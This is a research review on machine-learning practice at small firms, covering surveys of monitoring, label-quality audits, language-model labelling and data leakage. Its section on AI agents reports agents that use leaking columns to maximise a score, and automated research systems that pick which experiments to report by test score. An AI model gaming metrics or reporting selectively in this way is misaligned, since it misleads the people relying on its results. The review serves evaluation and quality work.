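Gao and colleagues recommend a regularly updated checklist of specific actions, particularly for small companies and open-source projects that have no formal safety procedures. They accept safety engineers' objection that a checklist cannot replace a careful analysis of what could go wrong, and present theirs as a stopgap. In their study, 79% of respondents agreed that vague policies and guidelines were a difficulty, which is a reason to want a checklist, but the study did not test whether developers with a checklist make fewer mistakes.

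### Small firms that build with AI

The most recent figures come from Pax8, a Denver company whose AI and cloud software is sold to small businesses through their IT providers. It surveyed 1,150 business leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden. Of the businesses that used AI, 67% had built at least one AI tool that was in regular use, and another 19% were working on a prototype (Constantin, *Two-thirds of small firms using AI now build their own tools*, 13 October 2026).

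Most of these tools are not in-house models. Among the builders, 52% were connecting AI to their other software in automated workflows, 46% were working on agents and 39% had built their own link to a provider's service. A third were customising or fine-tuning models, which is 22% of the businesses that use AI, or 29% if the builders include those with only a prototype.

Official figures are far lower than Pax8's. In the UK government's survey for 2025–26, 6% of AI-using businesses that handle digital data used it to develop, train or improve AI. Some firms have probably started building since then, and "customising" a model may include writing standing instructions for a chat assistant, which involves no training. Pax8 could also benefit from the higher figure, because owners who believe their competitors are building AI tools and struggling to control them are likely customers. This doesn't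 show that its figures are wrong, but the official ones are the safer guide to how many small firms train models.

Pax8 also found that 23% of builders in the UK, 36% in the United States and 45% in Sweden had a formal, documented review of the AI they had built. Another 41% of American builders said their reviews were consistent but undocumented. A review could be anything from a manager's signature to a proper test, and a firm that writes nothing down may still have measured recall on a good test set. The figures therefore show how often firms keep records, which matter when the person who built the model leaves.

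Swedish firms were also the most likely to have found staff using AI tools without approval, at 55%, compared with 24% in the UK. Firms with stricter reviews may discover more unapproved tools, just as people who monitor their models may notice more faults. But Sweden also had the highest share of builders working on agents, which might explain the difference instead, and a comparison of a few countries cannot show which explanation is right.

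### How the surveys compare

The table sets out the main results. Where a cell says "no figure", the published results contain none.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Labelling and data | Testing and review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimelewicz and colleagues | 188 practitioners, January to April 2022 | No figure | No figure | 33% said that under a fifth of projects in use had it |
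| Naveed and colleagues | 91 practitioners, published 2025 | No figure | No figure | 23% did not monitor |
| Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety | 135 practitioners, August to December 2025 | No figure | 49% ran A/B tests, 31% canary releases | About 40% of organisations had none (interim result) |
| DataTalks.Club | 79 people, probably 27 on this question, 2025–2026 | No figure | No figure | 30% did not monitor |
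| Gao and colleagues | 86 IT workers, published 2025 | Over 80% worked on data quality regularly | About 75% built test examples regularly | No survey figure; 7 of 16 interviewees monitored inputs and outputs |
| Pax8, reported by Constantin | 1,150 business leaders, published October 2026 | No figure | 23% to 45% of builders had formal, documented review, depending on country | No figure |

In the three surveys that count people or organisations without monitoring, the share ranged from 23% to 40%. Given the sample sizes, these figures are compatible. Respondents broadly agree about the causes. A lack of skills was a challenge for 54% of DataTalks.Club's respondents, and 83% of respondents to Gao and colleagues' survey agreed that a shortage of staff made failures harder to handle.

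None of these published results compares small firms with large ones. DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics* states that most of its respondents worked at companies with more than 1,000 staff. In the institute's survey, 37% of respondents, or about 50 people, worked at organisations with fewer than 250 staff, but the report does not show their answers separately. Naveed and colleagues report that 67% of their respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, but large companies such as banks can also have small teams. Pax8 surveyed small and medium-sized businesses and published its breakdown by country.

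Gao and colleagues contrast an interviewee in a small team, who relied on a spoken agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office, with another whose employer required staff to encrypt data before moving it. The researchers describe the second employer as a large company, but their table of interviewees lists it as small.

Zimelewicz and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could split the monitoring answers by company size. But with 160 answers, a gap between companies above and below 2,000 staff would have to be at least about 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Detecting a difference between companies above and below 250 staff would take a much larger sample.

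Self-selection probably makes practice look better than it is. People who answer a long questionnaire about running machine learning systems, or who belong to a community devoted to the subject, are likely to care about doing it well. If 30% of firms with a model monitor it, and these firms are three times as likely as the others to answer a survey, then 56% of the firms that respond will be ones that monitor. Self-selection could also make practice look worse than it is, if people answer because monitoring is giving them trouble. The firms that told Hopkins and Booth "we don't do ML" are unlikely to appear in any of these samples.

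Survey respondents, like interviewees, probably make their practices sound better than they are, and "monitoring" can mean very different things. In DataTalks.Club's survey, the most common monitoring tools were Prometheus and Grafana, which 37% used. According to Naveed and colleagues, practitioners use this pair to track response times and memory as well as a model's accuracy. An employee at the heater firm who checks a chart of response times every morning could truthfully report that the firm monitors its model, even if nobody ever looks for missed complaints.

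## Measurements of label quality

Surveys offer almost no figures on labelling. Researchers can measure label quality directly by having other people label the same examples and counting the differences, but they have done this mostly with published datasets and academic projects. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a small firm's own labels, though a few studies involve similar tasks at a similar scale.

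### Where small teams get their labels

The most obvious labellers are a firm's own staff, working in their spare hours. They know the products and customers, but they often work in a hurry and without a written rule, so two colleagues may label differently and one person's judgement may shift from week to week. Careful labelling is also slow. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) cites several software engineering studies in which experts produced 10 to 20 labels an hour that other experts would accept. Those experts were judging complicated items, such as how much work a software project would take. Customer messages are much quicker to sort, except for the doubtful ones.

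Many firms can use their records of past decisions as labels, such as which complaints led to an engineer's visit. These labels are free and plentiful, but they show what staff did, which may not have been right. If staff overlooked a complaint about a hot plug, it is recorded as not urgent, and the model learns to overlook similar ones. Sambasivan and colleagues reported that wrong decisions on insurance claims caused errors in this way. A model can also learn prejudice from past decisions. This is a risk for lenders such as Earnest, which, according to the Massachusetts attorney general, trained a model on its reviewers' decisions.

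Shops and apps often use clicks as labels. A click shows that something caught a person's attention, not that it was useful, and people can only click on what the system chose to show them. This led the shopping startup in Hopkins and Booth's study to recommend blurry pictures.

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) reports a survey of 298 professional annotators at five companies. The cause of problems they named most often was poor instructions, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor input data (45%). Annotators have some incentive to blame their clients, but the experiments described below support their answer. Workers paid by the item may also pass the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise texts had done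 so. Summarising suits chatbots particularly well, so the share may be lower for other tasks.

A firm can also get labels directly from a language model. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at less than a third of a cent per label. Language models typically err by making the same mistake on every similar example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this systematic error and warns that both systematic and random errors can distort results even when the model's labels agree closely with people's. A model trained on the labels learns systematic mistakes as if they were correct, whereas random ones partly cancel out.

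### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa is the usual way to correct the agreement between two people for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of examples to which both people gave the same label. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match if each had used each label the same number of times but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

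Suppose two people at the heater firm label the same 200 messages. Each marks four as urgent, and they agree on two.

| | Second person: urgent | Second person: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| First person: urgent | 2 | 2 |
| First person: not urgent | 2 | 194 |

The two labelers gave the same answer on 196 of the 200 messages, so observed agreement is 98%. If each had marked a random 2% of messages as urgent, both would have chosen "urgent" for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the messages and "not urgent" for 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so expected agreement is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

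Between them, the two people marked six messages as urgent, and they agreed on only two. A model that copied the first person perfectly would have a recall of 50% if the firm tested it against the second person's labels.

With so few urgent messages, kappa is also unstable. If the two people had agreed on one more urgent message, it would have been 0.74, and with one fewer it would have been 0.23. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had the same problem when they labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. In four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, they agreed on more than 85% of texts, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two people, was below 0.45. The heater firm can get a steadier figure by adding messages that contain words such as "smoke" or "shock", but that figure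 will describe the enriched sample, not the ordinary queue.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two labelers trained by the same manager may apply the same wrong rule.

### Errors in published datasets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known audit and covers ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not trained on that example, and flagged the labels that looked most doubtful. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest test sets, where they judged a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels, which implies that at least 3.3% of the labels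 in the test sets were wrong.

The label error rate across the ten datasets ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches, and was higher for automatically collected labels. Film reviews and Amazon product reviews, which take their labels from reviewers' star ratings, had error rates of 2.9% and 3.9%. These two datasets are probably the most similar to a small firm's data.

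The software also missed errors. Experts examined a sample of the ImageNet photographs it had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels. Including these would raise ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. However, in more than half of the extra cases, the photograph showed two objects and the label named only one, so the label was incomplete rather than false.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two later relabellings of the same 50,000 photographs. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the photographs under one relabelling and 15.7% under the other. The two agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the photographs, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how errors were counted.

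Even a low rate of labelling errors can ruin a test if the cases that matter are rare. Suppose the heater firm labels a month of messages and gets a random 3% wrong. It marks six of the 200 urgent complaints as not urgent, and 294 of the other 9,800 messages as urgent. About 60% of the messages labelled urgent are then not urgent, and a model that classified every message correctly would have a measured recall of about 40%. Real mistakes are less random, since few people would mistake a refund request for a fire risk, but the example shows why the firm should have a second person read every message labelled urgent.

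### How wrong labels can favour the wrong model

Wrong labels do the most harm in a comparison of two models when one model makes the same mistakes as the labellers. Suppose the heater firm's test set contains 200 urgent complaints, but staff marked 20 of them as not urgent because the customers described the danger mildly. Model A, trained on the same staff's labels, finds 160 of the 180 complaints labelled urgent and none of the 20 mislabelled ones. Model B, which the firm downloaded, finds 155 of the 180 and 18 of the 20. The firm measures a recall of 89% for A and 86% for B, so it chooses A. The true recall is 80% for A and 86.5% for B. The firm also counts the 18 mislabelled complaints that B found as false alarms.

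*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) documents a reversal in results when the labels changed. Most of the researchers work for Glite, a company that builds a dictionary for language learners. They tested four systems on choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, and scored each system's answers to 4,861 questions against three versions of the labels. SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems, and the other two are general language models.

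| System | Original labels | After a 2022 correction | After a further 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH ranked first on the original labels but trails GPT-5.5 by more than ten points on the latest ones. The 2026 correction is biased towards language models, because three professional lexicographers reviewed only the labels that several versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed. But the ranking had already reversed after the 2022 correction, and Claude Fable 5, which came out after the labels were selected for review, gained almost as much from the 2026 correction as GPT-5.5 did.

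Correcting wrong labels in a test set does not usually reverse the ranking of models. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected ImageNet's labels, the ranking of 34 models stayed much the same. In a simulation, a small model overtook a larger one only when the share of wrongly labelled photographs rose from about 3% to 9%. In Guo's study, correcting part of a test set built from difficult photographs moved the ten best models by at most two places. A small firm probably faces the greatest risk of a reversal when it compares a model trained on its own labels with one trained elsewhere, because only its own model has learned its staff's mistakes.

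### Labels from language models

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) examines a task much like the heater firm's. The task was to decide whether a tweet contained concrete information about a cyber threat. Two specialists independently labelled 2,000 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.89. An open language model, Llama 3.3, labelled another 11,451 for less than a dollar. The researchers then fine-tuned four small classifiers on 1,497 of the human labels, on all the machine labels, or on both, and tested them on 400 specialist-labelled tweets.

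Classifiers trained on machine labels had slightly lower F1 scores (92% to 93%) than those trained on human labels (94% to 95%). F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Recall was almost the same, and most of the difference came from extra false alarms. Three of the four classifiers did slightly worse when trained on both sets of labels than on human labels alone.

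This is encouraging for a firm that has no labels, but the setting differs from the heater firm's in three ways. About 62% of the tweets were relevant, whereas only 2% of the heater firm's messages are urgent. The researchers also left out the 103 tweets on which the specialists disagreed, which made the test easier. Finally, their instructions told the language model to choose "irrelevant" when uncertain, whereas a firm looking for safety complaints should tell it to choose "relevant".

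*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model that works with international accounting rules. Training on 4,930 examples on which three language models agreed gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on 1,616 human-labelled ones. The test included only 25 rules that were new to the model, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Language models also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, according to Nakamura and colleagues. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same texts using the same written rules. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. The models tended to disagree about the same texts as the researchers did. But the researchers had no training in the task and did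 not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard for comparison.

The failures mostly involve rare or subtle cases. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models labelling Bengali social media posts missed 80% of those that people had marked as hateful and 75% of those marked as sarcastic, choosing a neutral answer instead. The sample had only 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic posts, so the percentages are rough. But this is the most serious kind of mistake for the heater firm, because its neutral answer is "not urgent".

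In a grammatical task described in *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026), models did badly on rare categories regardless of the prompt or model size, and a single human annotator did better than all of them. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), language models also did worse than people at marking names in text, although both had the same written guidelines. The models marked some kinds of name too often and others too rarely. The researchers did not try to improve the prompt, so a better one might improve these results.

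Some firms use machine labels to answer a question rather than to train a classifier, for example whether one heater model attracts more safety complaints than another. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this use with 18 language models, 37 labelling tasks and 13 million labels. It checked whether machine and human labels led to the same conclusion in 2,361 comparisons between groups. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the small ones about half the time. The most common error was missing a real difference. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology, and the wording of the prompt had very little effect on it.

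Researchers wrongly found a difference about 10% of the time when they used 100 human labels and no machine labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a firm with a question about its own complaints may still get a more trustworthy answer by spending an afternoon reading a sample of them than by labelling the whole archive by machine. A small sample will miss small differences, however.

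### What cheap fixes achieved

Written instructions with examples have the strongest experimental support of any cheap fix for label quality. In *Quality Assured* (2024), which tested annotators at professional labelling companies, those with detailed instructions and pictures did far better at marking images than those with only brief text. Adding a quality check by a second worker brought no improvement at two of four companies and less than 2% at the others.

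In one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote vague rules to include clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They relabelled the same 100 texts, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. Two of the weaker language models did worse with the longer rules.

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, provide a cleaner test because they tried their new rules on texts they had not used to write them. They ran a language model on labelled examples and found the categories with the most errors. For each kind of error, they read five to ten texts to decide whether the model had ignored a clear rule, the label was wrong or the rule was unclear. They rewrote a rule only if the same gap appeared in most of the texts. The targeted errors became less common in both of their applications, news reports of political violence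 and statements about EU summits. A small firm could follow the same procedure in a day or two.

Tai and Li also point to a gap between trained and untrained labellers. The team that wrote the rules for the EU statements reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but other people who applied the published rules reached only about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some cases in conversation without writing the answers down. A small firm loses the same kind of unwritten decisions when the only person who labels its data leaves.

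Double-labelling a sample of 200 simple messages takes a second person about 50 minutes, at 15 seconds each. The experiments show that double-labelling exposes vague rules, but none compared a model built with it to one built without it, so they don't show that it improves the model by itself. The firm has to decide what to do with disagreements. Kurniawan and colleagues dropped theirs, but the heater firm's disputed messages probably include the ones about warm plugs, which it most needs to get right. Philippov and colleagues had three people judge each doubtful example and kept a label if two of them agreed, which removed 56 of 363 examples.

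Relabelling the examples where the model and the label disagree directs people's time to the labels most likely to be wrong. In the 2021 audit of ImageNet, experts found problems with 41% of the labels that the software had flagged, compared with 16% of the others. Philippov and colleagues sent 363 labels, about 7% of the total, for review, and the lexicographers changed 211 of them. In Guo's study, 61% of the photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong were mislabelled. A firm that collects its model's worst mistakes into a "hard" test set will therefore collect wrong labels too, unless someone checks them.

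*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a relabelling exercise at Duolingo, which is not a small firm. Duolingo's language experts had labelled short texts under broad guidelines. One trained annotator per language then relabelled a sample, made up mostly of disagreements, using more detailed rules. For whether a speaker was male or female, kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Using mostly disputed examples exaggerates the difference, but it still suggests that teams can read the same broad guideline in very different ways.

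Correcting training labels can also improve a model. Philippov and colleagues had a language model relabel all 226,036 examples in a standard training set, at a cost of $155 with an open model and $866 with GPT-5.5. About 21% of the labels changed. They then retrained three older systems, changing only the labels. With the GPT-5.5 labels, accuracy on the original test, which people had labelled years earlier, rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

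Relabelling can add new errors, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025). One cause is that people tend to accept a suggested answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers leaned towards a language model's suggestions on a subjective task. Duolingo's annotators therefore made their own judgement before anyone consulted the model's answer. Language models are also unreliable checkers. Guo had one person check 140 photographs from another test set, and that person found 14 wrong labels. Two leading language models jointly identified only one of them.

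A model tends to agree with wrong labels it has trained on, so the firm should compare each label with the prediction of a model that has not seen that example. This will still miss mistakes that the model and the staff both make. To estimate how many of these there are, the firm needs to read a small random sample of the labels that matched the predictions.

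## Checks of test sets and code

Even when every label is right, a test can make a model look much better than it is. The firm may choose a misleading measure, test on too few of the cases that matter or on the wrong kind of message, or let test data influence the model. Researchers have counted some of these errors in scientific papers, public code and, more recently, code written by AI agents. Nobody seems to have counted them in small firms' own code, so the evidence comes from similar work elsewhere.

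### How a test score misleads

The heater firm labels 1,000 messages for testing, 20 of them urgent. A model that flags nothing is 98% accurate. Another model finds 16 of the 20 urgent messages but raises 49 false alarms, so it is only 94.7% accurate. If the firm compared the two on accuracy, it would choose the model that never finds an urgent message.

The better measure is recall, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%. With so few cases, the firm also needs to know how far luck could have moved the figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, where p is the measured share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

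(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 0.75 and the margin is 0.17, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. In a normal month, the firm might miss between 16 and 84 urgent complaints. Here n is 20, not 1,000, because ordinary messages provide no information about recall, so adding a thousand refund requests to the test would not narrow the range. Even a model that found all 20 would have an interval from 84% to 100%.

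Firms with little data often use cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five parts and tests on each part in turn. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked the 95% interval that people usually report with this method on 2,047 public datasets and found that it contained the true value only about 55% of the time.

A model's score also may not reflect how much different errors cost. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) examined a public dataset of 7,043 telephone customers that researchers use to predict who will leave. Many studies set the model's cut-off score to get the best F1. Roy assumed that losing a customer costs two years of payments and that an offer to stay costs $50. Under these assumptions, the cheapest cut-off was five to ten times lower than the one with the best F1, and saved about $77,600 per 1,000 customers. This saving is too high because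 the calculation assumes that everyone who receives an offer stays. But the heater firm should probably set a low cut-off too, since missing a scorched plug is far worse than reading one extra message.

The test messages may also differ from the ones the model will receive. Suppose the firm tests only on emails, but 60 of its 200 urgent complaints a month arrive as short chat messages. If the model finds 80% of the urgent emails and half of the urgent chats, its real recall is 71%, not the 80% measured in the test. Leaving out difficult cases can also make a model look better than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A mismatch between test data and real use was also central to the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado,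 which sold a detector of AI-written text.

Repeated tuning is harder to notice. The firm changes a setting, checks the score on the test set, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. If it tries ten versions that each have a true recall of 80% and miss complaints independently of one another, the best one will find at least 18 of the 20 test complaints about nine times in ten. The firm would then report a recall of 90% or more. Real versions of a model tend to miss the same messages, which makes the effect smaller.

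The standard remedy is to split the labelled data into three parts. The firm trains on one part, compares versions on a second, called the validation set, and uses the test set once at the end. With only a few dozen urgent complaints, each part has very few, so many teams are tempted to skip the split.

### Four types of data leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted data leakage into eight types. Four problems probably cover most of what a small firm will meet.

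**Duplicates across the split.** A customer who gets no reply may send the same message again, so the firm's data can contain both copies. If the firm puts a random fifth of its messages in the test set, there is a 32% chance that one copy ends up in the training set and the other in the test set. The model is then tested on a message whose answer it has already seen. The firm can avoid this by removing duplicates before it splits the data.

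Software can also create near-duplicates. Many people balance rare and common cases with SMOTE, which invents new examples by blending similar real ones. If they run it before splitting the data into training and test sets, some of the invented training examples contain parts of test examples. In Roy's study, about 36% of the invented examples did, and F1 rose by 13.1 points on average across ten kinds of model. Giving the rare cases more weight instead produced no comparable rise.

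**Preparing the data before the split.** Most models need some data preparation, such as putting numbers on a common scale. If the firm calculates the scale from all its data before splitting off the test set, the test messages slightly influence training. This does little harm, but preparation that uses the labels can do a lot of harm.

Suppose the firm uses all 1,000 messages to choose the words that best separate urgent from ordinary ones, and only then splits the data. Some rare words will appear only in urgent messages by chance, and they will seem to work in the test because the firm chose them partly from the test messages. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with 200 rows of random numbers and random labels. The researchers picked the 25 columns out of 10,000 that best matched the labels, then split the data and trained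 a model. It scored 76%, although there was nothing to learn and guessing would score about 50%.

**Future information.** A test is misleading if the model uses information it would not have in real use, such as the tag "engineer sent", which staff add after dealing with a complaint. Splitting the data at random, as most tools do by default, also lets in future information. Suppose a faulty batch of heaters goes on sale in November and 30 customers report sparks. A random split puts most of these reports in the training data, so the model easily recognises the rest. In real use, it would have had no earlier reports to learn from when the first one arrived. Training on older messages and testing on the latest months gives a fairer result.

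A test score can be misleadingly high when one person's records are in both the training set and the test set. Suppose a customer writes six emails about the same sparking heater, all with the same signature and order number. If four are in the training set and two in the test set, the model can get those two right by recognising the signature. The firm should keep all of a customer's messages on the same side of the split. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, suggests comparing the score from a random split with the score from a split by person. A much higher score from the random split is a warning sign that the model is recognising individual people.

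Two studies measured how much these errors inflate a test score. Both used AUC, the percentage chance that a model scores a randomly chosen urgent case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 comparisons on eight datasets, each between a correct procedure and the same procedure with one error added. Roth did the same on a much larger scale.

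| Error | Rise in AUC, Sharma (points) | Rise in AUC, Roth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling numbers before the split | −0.01 | 0.5 at most |
| Duplicates in training and test | 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.4, depending on the algorithm |
| Choosing columns before the split | 1.9 | About 0, or 1.8 with many columns per row |
| Replacing each category with its share of positive labels before the split | 2.4 | Not given |
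| Splitting at random when the data change over time | Not tested | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several models on the test data | Not tested | 4.0 |
| Training with ten random starting points and reporting the best | Not tested | 4.5 |

Scaling before the split, a common textbook example of leakage, hardly mattered in either study. Choosing a model on the test data raised the score in 92% of Roth's datasets. The gain from picking a lucky starting point disappeared at about 5,000 rows, so small datasets are affected most. Leakage is also worse when categories are rare. When Sharma replaced categories with their share of positive labels, AUC rose by 5.9 points with two rows per category and by 0.6 points with 50. A firm that does this with product codes, many of which appear in only one or two complaints, comes close to giving the model the labels.

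Both studies used tables of numbers and categories, and Sharma added artificial columns to some of them to isolate each error. The errors' effects may differ in size for text. The reported effects are also averages, and on one dataset the category error alone added almost ten points.

### Counts in science and in public code

In 2022 Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 reviews in which researchers had checked papers in their own fields. The researchers had found errors in 329 papers across 17 fields, and leakage appeared in every review. Kapoor and Narayanan lowered the count to 294 papers in the peer-reviewed version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

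These totals are not error rates, because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, and will have missed errors. They also chose fields and papers in different ways, and the results range from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in one on satellite imaging. The totals also depend on how an error is defined. Of the same 62 radiology papers, the 2022 count includes all of them and the running list includes only 16.

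Kapoor and Narayanan checked one field, civil war prediction, by rerunning the code. Four papers had found that complex models beat logistic regression, a simple and much older method. All four contained leakage, and with the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. If a complex model easily beats a simple one, a small firm has reason to look for leakage before paying for the complex model.

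Yang and colleagues collected notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) from GitHub projects created in September 2021 and wrote a program that traces how data moves through the code without running it. The program flagged 29.6% of 107,603 notebooks. The most common problem was testing repeatedly on the same data with no separate final test (18.5%), followed by preparing the data before splitting it into training and test sets (12.3%) and overlap between the two sets (6.5%).

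To check the program, one of the researchers marked the leaks in 100 notebooks by hand. Where the marks and the program disagreed, a second researcher, a trained data scientist, helped settle the answer. They had to correct the marks in seven notebooks, so even experts who are looking for leakage miss some of it. Of the 100 notebooks, 40 contained leakage, which suggests a true rate between 31% and 50%. The program reported 41 problems, of which 40 were real, but it missed 19 others.

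Leaks are therefore probably more common than 29.6%. Their harm may be smaller than that figure suggests, because the most common preparation errors included scaling errors, which barely change a score. Some notebooks flagged for repeated testing may also have had a final test elsewhere.

Experience helped but did not solve the problem. The program flagged 33.0% of course assignments, 20.9% of notebooks in popular projects and 16.2% of tutorials. These results, and the finding that university researchers with specialist training make the same mistakes, are evidence against blaming firm size.

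### Code written by AI agents

Those notebooks date from before AI assistants could write a whole program. A firm without a specialist would now probably ask an agent to build its classifier. The clearest count of what happens then is in *LeakBench*, for which Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models to predict which hospital patients would die. Some columns in the data, such as the length of the stay, hold information that is unknown when a patient is admitted. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which columns leaked and could check the agents' choices automatically.

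Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used leaking columns in all ten of their runs when told only to get the highest AUC. When also told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later, neither used them in any of ten runs, though with so few runs the true rate for each could still be as high as 31%. In August 2026, agents using older models broke the same instruction more often, in nine runs of ten with DeepSeek's V3 and four of ten with GPT-4o, though the researchers no longer have the full logs of those runs.

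The problem also occurs without language models. A simple program that adds whichever column most improves the score also chose every leaking column, ten times out of ten. Whatever builds the model will use leaking data if the data raises the score and nobody has ruled it out. The heater firm can fix this with one sentence telling the agent that the prediction is made when a message arrives and must not use anything staff add afterwards.

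When the cases a model must find are rare, AUC can understate the damage from leaking columns. In 430,731 real hospital admissions, 2% of which ended in death, the leaking columns raised AUC by only 7 points but raised another measure, AUPRC, by 38. AUPRC is roughly the average share of alarms that are real as the cut-off falls to catch more cases. The heater firm's urgent messages are also 2% of the total, so a leak could raise AUC only slightly while making the model seem to raise far fewer false alarms than it really does.

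Agents also mix training and test data in more ordinary ways. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that several agent-written programs combined the two before scaling the numbers or filling in missing values. This is common in code from Kaggle, a website for modelling competitions, where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. *MLE-STAR* (2025) reports similar errors and adds a second agent that checks and corrects the data preparation before the code runs. Neither paper reports how often these errors occur. If most of them involve scaling, they do little harm.

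Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that run whole research projects on their own. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a system that had not seen those labels could not expect to score above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose which experiments to report partly by test score, preferring high scores even when training or validation results were weak. This is the same mistake as tuning on the test set, and a firm risks it when it asks an agent to "try some models and keep the best".

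Errors are also hard to find from an agent's report alone. In the same study, an automated checker that saw only the finished paper was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and the code, it was right 74% of the time. Firms should therefore keep both, but agents' projects are often incomplete. *Beyond the Text* (2026) reviewed 188 projects by research agents by hand and found that 92 lacked the evidence needed to check them, mostly because the data or the trained model was missing.

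People working alongside an agent may not catch its mistakes either. *MUSE* (2026) tested a system that watches data science agents and warns their users. In its user study, 56% of the agents' mistakes were unchecked assumptions about the data, such as what a column means, 16% were failures to look at missing values, and 12% came from relying on a single split. Users most often acted on warnings about the single split and largely ignored those about the meaning of the data. The heater firm's staff know what "date" or "status" means in its records, so warnings about meaning are the ones they are best placed to answer.

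Asking a coding assistant to review the code may not be enough. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) tested four assistants on code with planted errors. All four had trouble detecting when data was prepared before it was split into training and test sets, and when the same people appeared in both sets. Those assistants are now well out of date, and current ones are probably better.

### What tools and checklists caught

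Several free tools check code for leakage, but all of them miss a good deal. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension for a popular code editor that flags the same three problems as the program by Yang and colleagues and suggests corrections. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a small language model that runs on a firm's own computer to check code against 66 set questions. On hand-labelled notebooks, it found every case of preparation before the split, although about a third of these warnings were false alarms. It found only 18% of the cases of repeated testing and none of the overlaps between training and test data.

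These results are the opposite of what a small firm needs, because the tool was best at finding a type of error that often does little harm and worst at finding repeated testing, which raised scores by about four points in Roth's experiments. In published scientific code, another language model judged only five of the tool's 21 most serious warnings to be correct. Samsonau also found that several older tools had stopped working or lost their maintainers, so a tool that a firm depends on may break after a software update.

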